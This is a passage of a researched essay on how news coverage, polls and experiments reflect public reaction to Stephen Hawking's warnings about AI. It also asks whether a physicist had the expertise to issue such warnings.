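LADbible's *Stephen Hawking shared final warning for humanity shortly before he died*, which also refers to ChatGPT, misrepresents when he gave the warning. The "final warning" is his answer to the BBC, which the article itself dates to 2014. Hawking lived for more than three years after that interview and was still giving speeches about AI four months before he died.

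## What counts of news coverage show

Researchers who counted AI news stories found that most were about business or technology and that hopeful ones outnumbered gloomy ones. In May 2015, though, people close to the subject thought warnings like Hawking's were everywhere. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, wrote that the media "relentlessly focuses" on the concerns of Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates. A search for stories about Hawking's warnings will turn up plenty about doom and robots, but it doesn't show how common such stories were in AI coverage as a whole.

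### How researchers count news

For a content analysis, researchers choose a set of texts, write rules for coding them, and count what they find. The set might be every article in five newspapers that contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". Under the rules, coders might record each article's main topic, its tone and the kinds of people it quotes. Several coders usually read some of the same articles separately so the researchers can check whether they agree. If there are too many articles to read, the researchers take a random sample or train software to do the coding.

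Counts of news coverage depend heavily on the search terms. Hawking's most famous sentence on AI, from the BBC interview, contains "artificial intelligence" but not "existential risk", "ethics" or "robot". A search for any of the last three terms would miss a story about the interview unless the reporter had used that term elsewhere in it.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

The longest series comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017). Horvitz is the Microsoft researcher who said in 2015 that he didn't expect people to lose control of AI. He and Fast collected the more than 3 million articles the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 of them, and paid three online workers to rate each one on a five-point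 scale from pessimistic to optimistic. The workers also marked which hopes and fears from a list, such as better healthcare or loss of control, appeared in each paragraph.

Over the thirty years, which include the first two years of Hawking's warnings, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Both kinds became much more common after 2009.

The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. But Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a handful of articles could noticeably change the share for any one year.

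The figure of 231 is approximate, because Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers ticked it. They tested this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, by checking the ticked paragraphs themselves. About one in five was a false alarm. Requiring two votes removed the false alarms, but also 41 per cent of the genuine cases. If the workers were equally reliable about loss of control, roughly 187 of the 231 mentions were genuine. The count could also have missed some mentions, because the list had a separate entry for a harmful "singularity" in which machines replace or kill people. A worker who read Hawking's answer to the BBC could have ticked that entry and left loss of control blank.

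Fast and Horvitz's paper mentions Hawking once, in a passage quoted from a 2015 article about what leads "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking to worry". They use the passage to illustrate the growth of ethical concerns, and the first worry it describes is that machines will make decisions without having any morality. The journalist uses the two men as shorthand for a set of fears, but this one passage doesn't show how often journalists did so.

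To see whether the trend went beyond one newspaper, the researchers used the coded paragraphs to train software to recognise the fear of losing control of AI. They ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence and found much the same trend. This is some evidence that ordinary people were discussing the fear more, but Reddit users share and discuss news stories, so the two trends aren't independent. Hawking also took questions about AI on Reddit in 2015.

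### Mostly business

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, looked at five American papers from January 2009 to September 2018. They found over 2,000 articles containing "artificial intelligence" and coded a random sample of 399. (They give the total as 2,485, but the figures for the five papers add up to 2,211. The difference is exactly the number of articles from the Los Angeles Times, so they probably counted that paper twice.)

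About 35 per cent of the articles were mainly about business and the economy, and about 24 per cent were mainly about science and technology. Threats from AI were the main topic of 34 articles, or 8.5 per cent. Half of these also discussed benefits, so even stories about threats were often more balanced than the most alarming headlines about Hawking.

Chuan and colleagues report that 211 articles in the sample mentioned a benefit and 190 a risk. Their table of topics implies 195 and 188, which puts benefits only slightly ahead. The risks mentioned most often were the technology's shortcomings, job losses and privacy. Articles that mentioned a threat to human existence tended to be vague about it, while those on jobs or privacy were more specific. Newspapers therefore passed on the idea of extinction with little of the reasoning behind it, as did most reports of the BBC interview.

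British coverage was even more commercial. In a 2018 factsheet, *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The products ranged from running shoes to sex robots. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Reporters rarely asked whether AI was the best way to solve a given problem.

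*From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a smaller study of three newspapers and a cable news channel, helps to explain how alarm could be familiar but not typical. The University of Delaware thesis found that the two most common ways of presenting AI were as social progress and as a Pandora's box or Frankenstein's monster, but that most stories were positive.

*AI in the headlines* (Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević, 2020) covers 254 articles from 2014 to 2018, found by searching for phrases such as "artificial intelligence" close to words such as "ethics" or "moral". It classes 173 as balanced or neutral, 55 as critical and 26 as enthusiastic. The focus on ethics may explain why critical articles outnumbered enthusiastic ones. The issues raised most often were prejudice, with 57 mentions, and privacy, with 55, both harms from systems that already existed.

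Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, found that coverage grew more critical. They used software to sort 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo, published between January 2010 and May 2021, and to score their tone. The software also looked for four kinds of risk: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and misinformation. More than half the articles mentioned at least one of these, most often bias. The software did not look for extinction or loss of control. Hawking mentioned surveillance in Beijing, but he was hardly known for warning about biased data, so crediting him with the more critical coverage would require much more evidence.

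The people who built AI often had the opposite impression of the coverage. Many computer scientists and technologists in private companies complained of relentlessly negative stories obsessed with "killer robots", according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Their impression and Krakovna's may reflect which stories they read. Someone interested in whether AI is dangerous reads stories about danger, many of which featured Hawking and Musk, while Brennen and Nielsen also counted stories about products such as running shoes.

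Article counts also give every article the same weight. A short item about a company's new chatbot counts as much as Hawking's warning on the BBC's website, though far more people probably read, shared and remembered the warning. None of these studies measured readership, so Hawking's warnings could make up a small share of the articles but a much larger share of what people remembered about AI.

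### The rise that began in 2009

The New York Times began publishing many more articles about AI well before Hawking's warnings of 2014. Fast and Horvitz date the start of the rise to late 2009, more than four years before the joint article. They say the cause is unclear, but mention that neural networks were becoming successful again and that a front-page story had covered a meeting at Asilomar, where computer scientists discussed the long-term future of AI. The Future of Life Institute held its conference at the same place eight years later. Horvitz co-chaired the panel behind the earlier meeting, so he was assessing a possible effect of his own work.

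The newspaper was also covering the fear of losing control by then. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2009 article about scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to "loss of human control" over computer systems. Hawking's later warnings can't have started this rise or introduced the newspaper's readers to the fear.

Hawking was already world-famous when he told *Focus* in 2001 that computers might take over, but AI coverage didn't rise sharply until eight years later. A single interview with a German magazine isn't comparable to the 2014 campaign, but the delay suggests that his warnings could draw wide coverage only if editors were already interested in AI.

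The timing argument has a limit, because a rise that began without Hawking could still have sped up because of him. Most of the growth did come after his best-known warnings. Chuan and colleagues chose their sample in proportion to the number of articles published each year, so the size of the sample in each year shows how coverage grew. Their percentages for each year's main topic imply these numbers:

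| Year | Articles in the sample |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 4 |
| 2010 | 6 |
| 2011 | 6 |
| 2012 | 9 |
| 2013 | 8 |
| 2014 | 10 |
| 2015 | 24 |
| 2016 | 67 |
| 2017 | 123 |
| 2018 (to 16 September) | 142 |

The sample included roughly one article in six, so the ten articles from 2014 represent about 60, or little more than one a week across five newspapers. Coverage more than doubled in 2015, and in 2017 it was about twelve times its 2014 level.

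Hawking and Musk may have drawn editors to the subject, but other explanations fit that growth just as well, particularly for 2016. In March of that year, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol, and the match got enough coverage in China and the United States for a separate content analysis, *Anthropomorphizing AlphaGo*. Companies were also selling more products that used AI, and business was the main topic in every year from 2012 except 2015, when science and technology overtook it. If Hawking's warnings had directly driven the growth, threats would probably have been the main topic in at least one of those years.

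Nguyen and Hekman found a steadier rise in their four outlets, where the number of articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015 and peaked in 2018. They counted only articles that mentioned AI at least twice in the text, or once in the title or summary, which left out many passing references. Their results differ from those of Chuan and colleagues on how steep the rise was, but in both studies the rise continued well past 2014.

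### When existential risk caught on

Counts of all AI stories can hide a change in one theme. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, studied Twitter from 2007 to 2018 and found that people who linked AI with risk mostly had existential risk in mind. This association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. No disaster had prompted it, and they attribute it to experts who had taken public positions.

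This is the best evidence in any of the counts that public warnings made a difference. It is compatible with the rise that began in 2009, because Fast and Horvitz measured when interest in AI in general grew, while Neri and Cozman measured when one idea about it spread. Hawking's BBC interview falls in the right quarter, but so does Musk's remark about summoning a demon, and Bostrom's book had come out only a few months earlier. Musk also posted about AI on Twitter, so he could reach its users more directly than Hawking could.

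*Tweeting AI* (2017) compared tweets about AI by experts and by other users and found that both groups were positive about its progress, though the experts were somewhat less so. People who are positive about AI in most of their tweets can still think of extinction when someone mentions its dangers.

Newspapers seem to have adopted the vocabulary later. In June 2023, Nerlich searched the news database Nexis for "existential risk" together with AI (*Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, 2023). She found more than 2,000 English-language items since 2005, with a clear increase from around 2017. She read the 200 or so from British newspapers to find the main speakers and arguments. Hawking appears in 2014 as one of the four signatories of the joint article, and in 2015 for the weapons letter and his answer to the BBC. From 2015 on, Musk came up more often, alongside Rees and Bostrom.

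A blog post by one reader can't settle much. Nerlich also searched for an exact phrase, which is a serious limitation because the search would have missed any story that simply reported Hawking's BBC answer. The increase from 2017 may partly reflect journalists learning a new term for a danger they had been covering for years. Nerlich gives raw totals, which would have grown along with AI news even if existential risk had stayed the same small part of it. She also dates the weapons letter to the beginning of 2015, but the letter Hawking signed then was the research letter.

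In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to find topics in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024, and interviewed 57 AI professionals. One of the three main debates they identify is about the morality of using AI, particularly whether to slow or speed up its development. Their data start in the year Hawking died, so they can show how the debate continued after his death but not how it differed from the debate in earlier years.

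### Nobody has counted Hawking

No published study appears to give the share of AI stories that mention Hawking. The nearest figure comes from the Reuters Institute, which found that 12 per cent of the British articles mentioned Musk. Its summary gives no such figure for Hawking. Musk's figure can't be used to estimate Hawking's, because Musk also ran companies that made news. A story about Tesla's self-driving cars could mention him without referring to human extinction. The British articles also date from well after the warnings of 2014 and 2015.

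Chuan and colleagues recorded whether each article cited business people, scientists, politicians, celebrities or several other kinds of source. Business people appeared in 64.7 per cent of the articles and scientists in 29.1 per cent. They gave no result for celebrities and didn't say how they would classify Hawking, who was both a scientist and a celebrity. Counting him as a scientist would have made the coverage look better informed about AI than it was.

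Counting the news articles about AI that name Hawking would be fairly easy. For *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024), Hernandes and Corsi, who work at the Cambridge institute that Hawking opened in 2016, used software to pick out the names of people, places and organisations in 3,560 Brazilian articles. The articles date from 2023 and 2024 and are mostly about AI at work and new products, but the same method would work on older ones. The data behind *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* can be downloaded, so someone could start by searching them for Hawking's name.

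Media-monitoring companies already report on coverage of individuals. CARMA, which sells media analysis, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk dominated media attention to AI in the first half of 2026. Unlike Hawking, both run companies that develop AI.

### Why a trend can't isolate one speaker

Even an exact count of mentions of Hawking wouldn't measure his influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI in one year and 300 the next, and that stories about loss of control rise from 4 to 15. Their number has nearly quadrupled, but their share has risen only from 4 to 5 per cent, so how much the theme grew depends on whether one uses the number or the share.

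Now suppose that 10 of the 15 stories name Hawking. If the editor would have run six of them anyway, with a quotation from Musk instead, Hawking added only four. He may also have added stories that don't name him, because a reporter who first heard of the problem from Hawking might later write about it by interviewing Russell. If that accounts for two of the other five, his total is six. The archive would look the same whether he added four stories, six or ten.

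Researchers could do better by counting stories day by day. If stories about loss of control rose sharply on 2 and 3 December 2014 and fell back within a week, it would be reasonable to attribute most of the spike to the BBC interview, because slower changes such as progress in neural networks don't cause overnight jumps. Researchers could also count stories around 1 May 2014, when The Independent ran the joint article, and compare both results with coverage after Musk's speech in October. Daily counts would show how much immediate coverage each warning got, but they would be much less useful for measuring any lasting effect, since other events would soon affect the numbers too.

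The newspaper studies mostly report their figures by year, which rules out even this comparison because the joint article, Bostrom's book, Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" and the BBC interview all date from 2014.

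## What polls and experiments say about the public's view

Pollsters began asking the public about the dangers of AI within two weeks of Hawking's BBC interview. Many people called AI a threat to human survival when a question suggested it, but few picked it when asked to choose likely causes of extinction from a list. It is much harder to tell whether Hawking had persuaded any of them.

### Polls in Hawking's lifetime

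YouGov's *Young people most worried about A.I. apocalypse*, published on 15 December 2014, thirteen days after Hawking's interview, opens with his sentence about the end of the human race. YouGov had asked Americans whether they agreed with his prediction, and 27 per cent said AI "probably would" lead to the end of humanity, while 50 per cent said it "probably would not". Among people under 30, 38 per cent expected AI to end humanity, compared with 17 per cent of those over 65.

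These answers don't show how many people agreed with Hawking, because he had said only that full AI "could" end the human race. Someone who thought this possible but unlikely would agree with him but still have to answer "probably would not". YouGov also reported no results from a comparison group whose question didn't mention Hawking, so it is unclear whether his name raised or lowered the 27 per cent.

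Monmouth University in New Jersey polled 1,005 American adults by telephone between 30 March and 2 April 2015. Its questions did not mention Hawking. Interviewers asked how worried people were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen per cent were very worried and 28 per cent somewhat worried, while 55 per cent were not too worried or not worried at all. A larger share, 72 per cent, thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy.

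The 12 per cent of respondents who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were no more likely to be worried than those who had heard nothing at all (44 per cent, against 47 per cent). If alarming news stories had caused the worry, the first group should have been more worried, so this counts against a large effect of news coverage. Education complicates the comparison, because college graduates were more likely to have heard a lot about AI and much less likely to worry about it (28 per cent, against 54 per cent of people with a high school education or less). That difference could hide a modest effect of the news.

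CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) surveyed 1,021 American adults by phone between 5 and 9 February. Asked where they would take refuge from a robot army, 32 per cent chose the nearest military base, 6 per cent the faculty lounge at MIT and 3 per cent Stephen Hawking's house. Hawking's inclusion was a joke that only works if people connect him with artificial intelligence, but the 3 per cent does not measure how much they trusted him. On a more serious question, 30 per cent thought artificial intelligence was a greater threat to humanity than human intelligence, and about two-thirds thought the reverse. Sixty-eight per cent wanted every AI device to have an off button, while 15 per cent thought this pointless because the machines would turn themselves back on.

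Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported a British Science Association survey in which 36 per cent of respondents in Britain believed that the development of AI "poses a threat to the long term survival of humanity". Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) names YouGov as the pollster. In the same year, YouGov also asked Britons to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and only 5 per cent chose robots or AI, according to its *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023). It is much easier to agree that AI is a threat when it is the only one mentioned than to rank it above nuclear war.

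### The missing poll from before the interview

Only a poll that asked the same question shortly before and shortly after the BBC interview of 2 December 2014 could show whether it changed people's minds. The closest comparison is a question about whether AI would do society more good than harm, which Cambridge Reports asked Americans in 1987 and Monmouth repeated in 2015. The share expecting more harm rose from 39 to 42 per cent, within Monmouth's margin of error of 3.1 points. The share expecting more good fell from 20 to 11 per cent, while the share expecting equal amounts of both rose from 29 to 43 per cent.

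People had therefore become less hopeful about AI at some point in those 28 years, but exactly when is unknown. The question also covers every kind of harm, so someone worried only about jobs could answer "more harm."

Even well-timed polls might have missed an effect. The results of two polls of about 1,000 people each would have to differ by roughly 4 points before anyone could be confident that opinion had moved. If Hawking's warning had newly worried 2 per cent of American adults, or about five million people, two such polls probably wouldn't have detected the change.

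When Monmouth repeated its extinction question with 805 adults in January 2023, 55 per cent were very or somewhat worried, up from 44 per cent in 2015 (Monmouth University, 2023). The rise is probably real, although the 2023 poll had a margin of error of 5.7 points. That margin accounts for the sample design, while the 3.1 points reported for 2015 does not. Over the same period, the share who had heard a lot about AI almost tripled, from 12 to 35 per cent. Despite the increased worry about extinction, the balance of good and harm that people expected from AI barely changed.

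When the poll was taken, Hawking had been dead for nearly five years and ChatGPT had been out for two months. His warnings may have contributed to the rise, but so may anything else people saw or read about AI in those eight years.

YouGov has repeatedly asked Britons about the causes of extinction, so its results give a better idea of when opinion changed. It reports that concern about AI "suddenly increased" in 2023, by ten points, after six years of tracking. It points to ChatGPT and to a statement on extinction signed by senior figures in AI. Hawking's speeches in Beijing and Lisbon, his death and his last book all fell within the earlier, flatter years, which suggests that his later warnings did little to make Britons put AI among the top threats. The polls can't show whether the BBC interview had an effect, because it came before the first of them.

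### How much the question matters

Pollsters have sometimes tested whether prominent supporters change people's answers. In April 2023, after an open letter had called for a six-month pause in some AI development, YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 American citizens to one of three versions of a question about a pause. Among those whose version didn't mention the letter, 57 per cent supported a pause. Support was 61 per cent among those told that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, and why, and 60 per cent among those also given the critics' reply.

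With about 330 people answering each version, a gap of 4 points could easily be chance. The wording that mentioned technology leaders had drawn 69 per cent support in a much larger YouGov poll shortly before, and the gap between that result and the test's result for the same wording was twice the gap between the test's two versions. The test also mentioned the supporters and their argument together, and it named nobody. No pollster appears to have tested the effect of Hawking's name by randomly including or omitting it.

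Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and asked different groups whether people should carefully manage "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots". The choice of term made no detectable difference to the answers, according to the appendix from the Center for the Governance of AI, the Oxford group where they worked. That is mildly reassuring about the headlines that turned Hawking's AI into robots, though a picture of a Terminator changes more than the wording.

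The kind of judgement people had to make did change their answers. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 46 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, but 25 per cent said the same of an alien invasion. That month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 Americans to pick the single most likely cause of extinction. It estimates that 4 per cent of the public would choose AI and 42 per cent nuclear war. It also estimates that 72 per cent worried little or not at all in their daily lives about any harm from AI.

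| Poll | Country and sample | Question, shortened | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Dec 2014 | US | Will AI lead to the end of humanity, as Hawking warned? | 27% probably would |
| Monmouth University, Mar–Apr 2015 | US, 1,005 | How worried are you that AI could threaten the human race's existence? | 44% very or somewhat |
| CBS News, Feb 2016 | US, 1,021 | Is human or artificial intelligence the greater threat to humanity? | 30% artificial |
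| British Science Association, Mar 2016 | Britain | Does AI threaten humanity's long-term survival? | 36% yes |
| YouGov, 2016 | Britain | Which three causes of extinction are most likely? | 5% included AI |
| Monmouth University, Jan 2023 | US, 805 | Same as in 2015 | 55% very or somewhat |
| YouGov, Apr 2023 | US, 1,000 | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat |
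| Rethink Priorities, Apr 2023 | US, 2,444 | Which cause of extinction is most likely? | 4% AI |
| Rethink Priorities, Jun 2023 | US, 2,407 | How likely is AI to cause extinction by 2100? | Median 15% |

The answers behind the last row also varied widely. The average was 26 per cent, because some people gave very high figures, but the most common answer was about 1 per cent.

Polls differ even on which age group is more worried. In Monmouth's telephone poll of January 2023, 61 per cent of people aged 55 and over feared for the human race, against 46 per cent of those under 35. In YouGov's online poll three months later, 60 per cent of the young were concerned, against 30 per cent of the old. Such large discrepancies make it hard to trace Hawking's influence through differences of a few points.

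The most recent polls show a wary public, but their questions again differ from earlier ones. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. None of the published results concerns extinction, so they can't extend Monmouth's series. In a King's College London survey in Britain, reported in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, 24 per cent thought AI was positive for humanity and 39 per cent disagreed. People have now used AI systems themselves and heard warnings from the companies that make them, so recent polls are a poor guide to how Hawking's warnings affected opinion a decade ago.

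### What a name adds to a message

Researchers can isolate the effect of a messenger with a source-cue experiment, in which randomly chosen groups read the same message under different names. In a hypothetical example, one large group reads a warning that AI could end the human race attributed to Hawking, and another reads the same warning attributed to an unknown computer scientist. If average concern on a ten-point scale is 6.1 in the Hawking group and 5.8 in the other, the difference of 0.3 is the effect of the name, because nothing else differed. Nobody appears to have published this experiment with Hawking's name on a warning about AI, so the evidence comes from experiments with other experts.

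Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*, had 498 people rate their trust in fictional experts on subjects such as nutrition and policing, using short biographies in which each detail varied at random. A relevant degree raised trust by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move an expert from the middle of the ratings to above roughly 70 per cent of them. Recognition from other scientists raised it by 0.41, and a large social media following by only 0.09.

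Hawking had no relevant degree, but he was famous and scientists held his work in physics in very high regard. Going by these figures, his fame would have helped him least. But a stranger with many followers is a weak stand-in for a man whom readers had known for decades as a genius. Güngör and colleagues also found that one good credential improved people's impressions of the others. Participants who read that an expert had a relevant degree tended to think the expert had studied the topic longer and attended a better university, whatever the biography said. Readers may similarly have assumed that a brilliant physicist knew a lot about computers.

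In a further experiment, 1,776 people read about the author of a bestselling book on abortion. Some learned that the author was medically qualified, and others that the author was a mechanical engineer with less research experience. They trusted the doctor more, but whether the author shared their own view mattered more than twice as much. AI extinction was far less partisan than abortion in 2014, so the effect was probably smaller for Hawking. Still, people could easily have overlooked his field if they already feared AI, or brought it up if they wanted to dismiss him.

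People notice when a scientist comments outside their own field. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 105 students, 110 people online and 105 members of the Australian public. Participants read short news stories in which one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable. The critic worked either in the relevant field or in a different one. For example, the same professor was an evolutionary ecologist in some versions and a microbiologist in others. All three samples trusted the original scientist more when the critic worked in a different field, by 0.39 standard deviations among the students.

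Those participants always saw two experts together. Most readers of the stories about Hawking's BBC interview saw only him, because reporters had left out the AI specialists who disagreed. Those readers could tell that he was a physicist, but they had no AI specialist's opinion to compare with his.

Hawking would not necessarily have lost much public trust by taking sides. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) surveyed 2,453 Americans about scientists who recommend solutions to problems such as flu and climate change. Advocacy was associated with higher credibility in some cases and lower credibility in one. The survey did not cover AI, and Hawking usually recommended more research, which is among the least controversial things a scientist can advocate.

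### Warnings about AI in particular

Studies of AI warnings tend to change the message along with the messenger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read a text by Stuart Russell, the programmer Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* news story. The texts differed, so if Russell's readers reacted more strongly than Joy's, the cause could be his reputation or his argument.

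Hearing a long argument about AI risk can change people's views considerably. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk followed by a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, if its development went on unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The change was smaller among people who already knew the subject. People who go to a talk on AI risk aren't typical, as their starting estimate suggests, and answers from the same evening can't show whether the change lasted. The audience also heard a much longer argument than Hawking's readers, who mostly saw a single sentence.

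Warnings about extinction may also be poor at getting people to act. In message tests with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Hawking warned about jobs too, but newspapers made his sentence about AI ending the human race famous.

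### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics think the warnings were worse than ineffective, because attention to a hypothetical superintelligence takes time away from work on biased software and surveillance, which already hurt people. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the law professor Ryan Calo published "There is a blind spot in AI research" in *Nature* in 2016. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite it for the concern that misguided fears about AI may divert resources in unproductive directions.

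Others have made similar criticisms. In *Scary Robots*, a study of how the British public responds to AI, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal warn that exaggerated hopes and fears can both harm society. A humanities scholar in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* says that stories like Bostrom's and Tegmark's are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean they describe the greatest risk. In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) partly blame prominent figures who overestimate their own understanding of AI, though they propose this explanation without measuring it. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors told people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Huw Price, the philosopher who co-founded CSER, quotes and disputes that line in *Big bang, low bar*.

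Hoes and Gilardi tested whether headlines about extinction make people care less about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

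Headlines about extinction made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They didn't reliably reduce concern about present harms, and in February they raised the rating of AI's capacity for such harms by 0.18 points. Participants in every group of the June experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

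One result did point towards distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The larger June experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could also be chance. A few headlines probably don't distract people much, if at all.

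Reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from reading them for years, however. By 2024 the control group had also lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT and extinction. If that coverage had already distracted people, the experiments could detect only what five more headlines added. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, whereas an editor with one front page or a minister with one bill has to choose between risks.

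Crawford and Calo were mostly concerned about resources, which the ratings don't measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on funding, regulation and agenda-setting an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the charge of distraction largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. That counts against the critics but doesn't refute them, since attention to present harms might have grown faster if people had talked less about extinction.

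### Hawking's own effect

Researchers could still run the missing experiment with Hawking's name, but it would measure how much his name influences people who have used chatbots and heard similar warnings from leading AI researchers. In the spring of 2015, by contrast, 35 per cent of Americans told Monmouth that they had heard nothing at all about recent developments in AI, and pollsters can no longer find out what Americans thought in November 2014.

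Hawking's largest contribution was probably to bring the warning to more people. A source-cue experiment, which varies the name attached to a warning, would not measure this because every participant reads the warning. Outside the laboratory, most people would never have come across the same sentence from an unknown computer scientist. Hawking's name could therefore have changed public opinion even if it made the warning no more convincing.

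## Whether a physicist had the standing to warn about AI

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told people to ignore Elon Musk's fears about AI because "He's no computer scientist", according to a ZDNet headline cited in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Hawking wasn't a computer scientist either, which doesn't make his argument false. But most people couldn't check the argument and had to decide whom to believe, so it matters how much he knew about AI and whether a physicist's opinion deserved extra weight.

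### What kind of expert he was

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) argue that scientists' advice deserves special value because of their experience of the particular subject, whether or not they have a formal qualification in it. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the research, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently with researchers without being able to do it. The standard example of interactional expertise is Harry Collins himself, who spent years studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. He can talk about their work well enough to pass for an expert, though he can't perform the experiments or work through the mathematics.

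Hawking had contributory expertise on black holes but not in AI. Collins and Evans write that, outside their own specialism, scientists "have nothing special to offer" to technical decisions and belong with the general public. They trace the opposite view to the 1950s and 1960s, when people thought good scientific training let someone speak with authority in their own field and often in others. Much of the deference to Hawking on AI looks like a remnant of that attitude.

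He might still have had interactional expertise. Online notes on the later book, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), list several levels of knowledge below this. The lowest is "beer-mat knowledge", such as knowing how a bishop moves without being able to play chess. Popular understanding goes deeper but is only good enough for settled science, and the danger from AI was not settled. Someone with primary source knowledge has read the specialists' own papers, but may not know which of them the specialists take seriously.

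Hawking's Reddit answers put him at about this last level, since he named Steve Omohundro's argument about survival and resources and applied it correctly to a biologist's objection. His Beijing talk was more technical, but it is weaker evidence because he took its questions about superintelligence from the document attached to the 2015 research letter. The best test of interactional expertise would be a long, unscripted conversation with AI researchers. Hawking may have had such conversations with his fellow advisers, but his public statements on AI were prepared speeches, articles and short or selected answers.

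Collins and Evans also use the phrase "distance lends enchantment" for outsiders' tendency to become certain too soon. Researchers in the middle of a dispute keep hearing counter-arguments, so they make up their minds more slowly than other scientists, who learn about it from simplified accounts. Hawking's statement to the BBC that humans "would be superseded" fits this pattern, but his warning on Reddit that AI researchers had no consensus about timing does not. He was more cautious there than Rodney Brooks, who was willing to say "centuries".

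It is also hard to say who the insiders were. Collins and Evans mean a small group of scientists, perhaps a dozen, whose experiments or theoretical work are directly relevant to the disputed question. In 2014 most AI researchers were building systems that recognised images or steered robots, and very few were studying whether people could control a superintelligence. Collins, a sociologist, had himself joined an earlier controversy about AI, contributing what he knew about the nature of knowledge. He evidently didn't think that only the people who wrote the programs could say anything useful about them.

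### Trespassing, alone and in company

*Epistemic Trespassing*, by the philosopher Ballantyne (2019), discusses people who are competent in one field and pass judgment in another where they aren't. Its main example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat diseases such as cancer. Medical researchers ran studies and found no such effect. Pauling accused them of fraud, and vitamin C manufacturers helped pay for his campaign.

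Ballantyne argues that an expert needs enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. This is difficult with what he calls hybridized questions, which require several fields to answer properly. Explaining the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, for example, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI could end the human race is also a hybridized question, involving physics (can a machine match a brain?), computer science (how does it get its goals?), and economics and politics (what will companies and governments do about it?).

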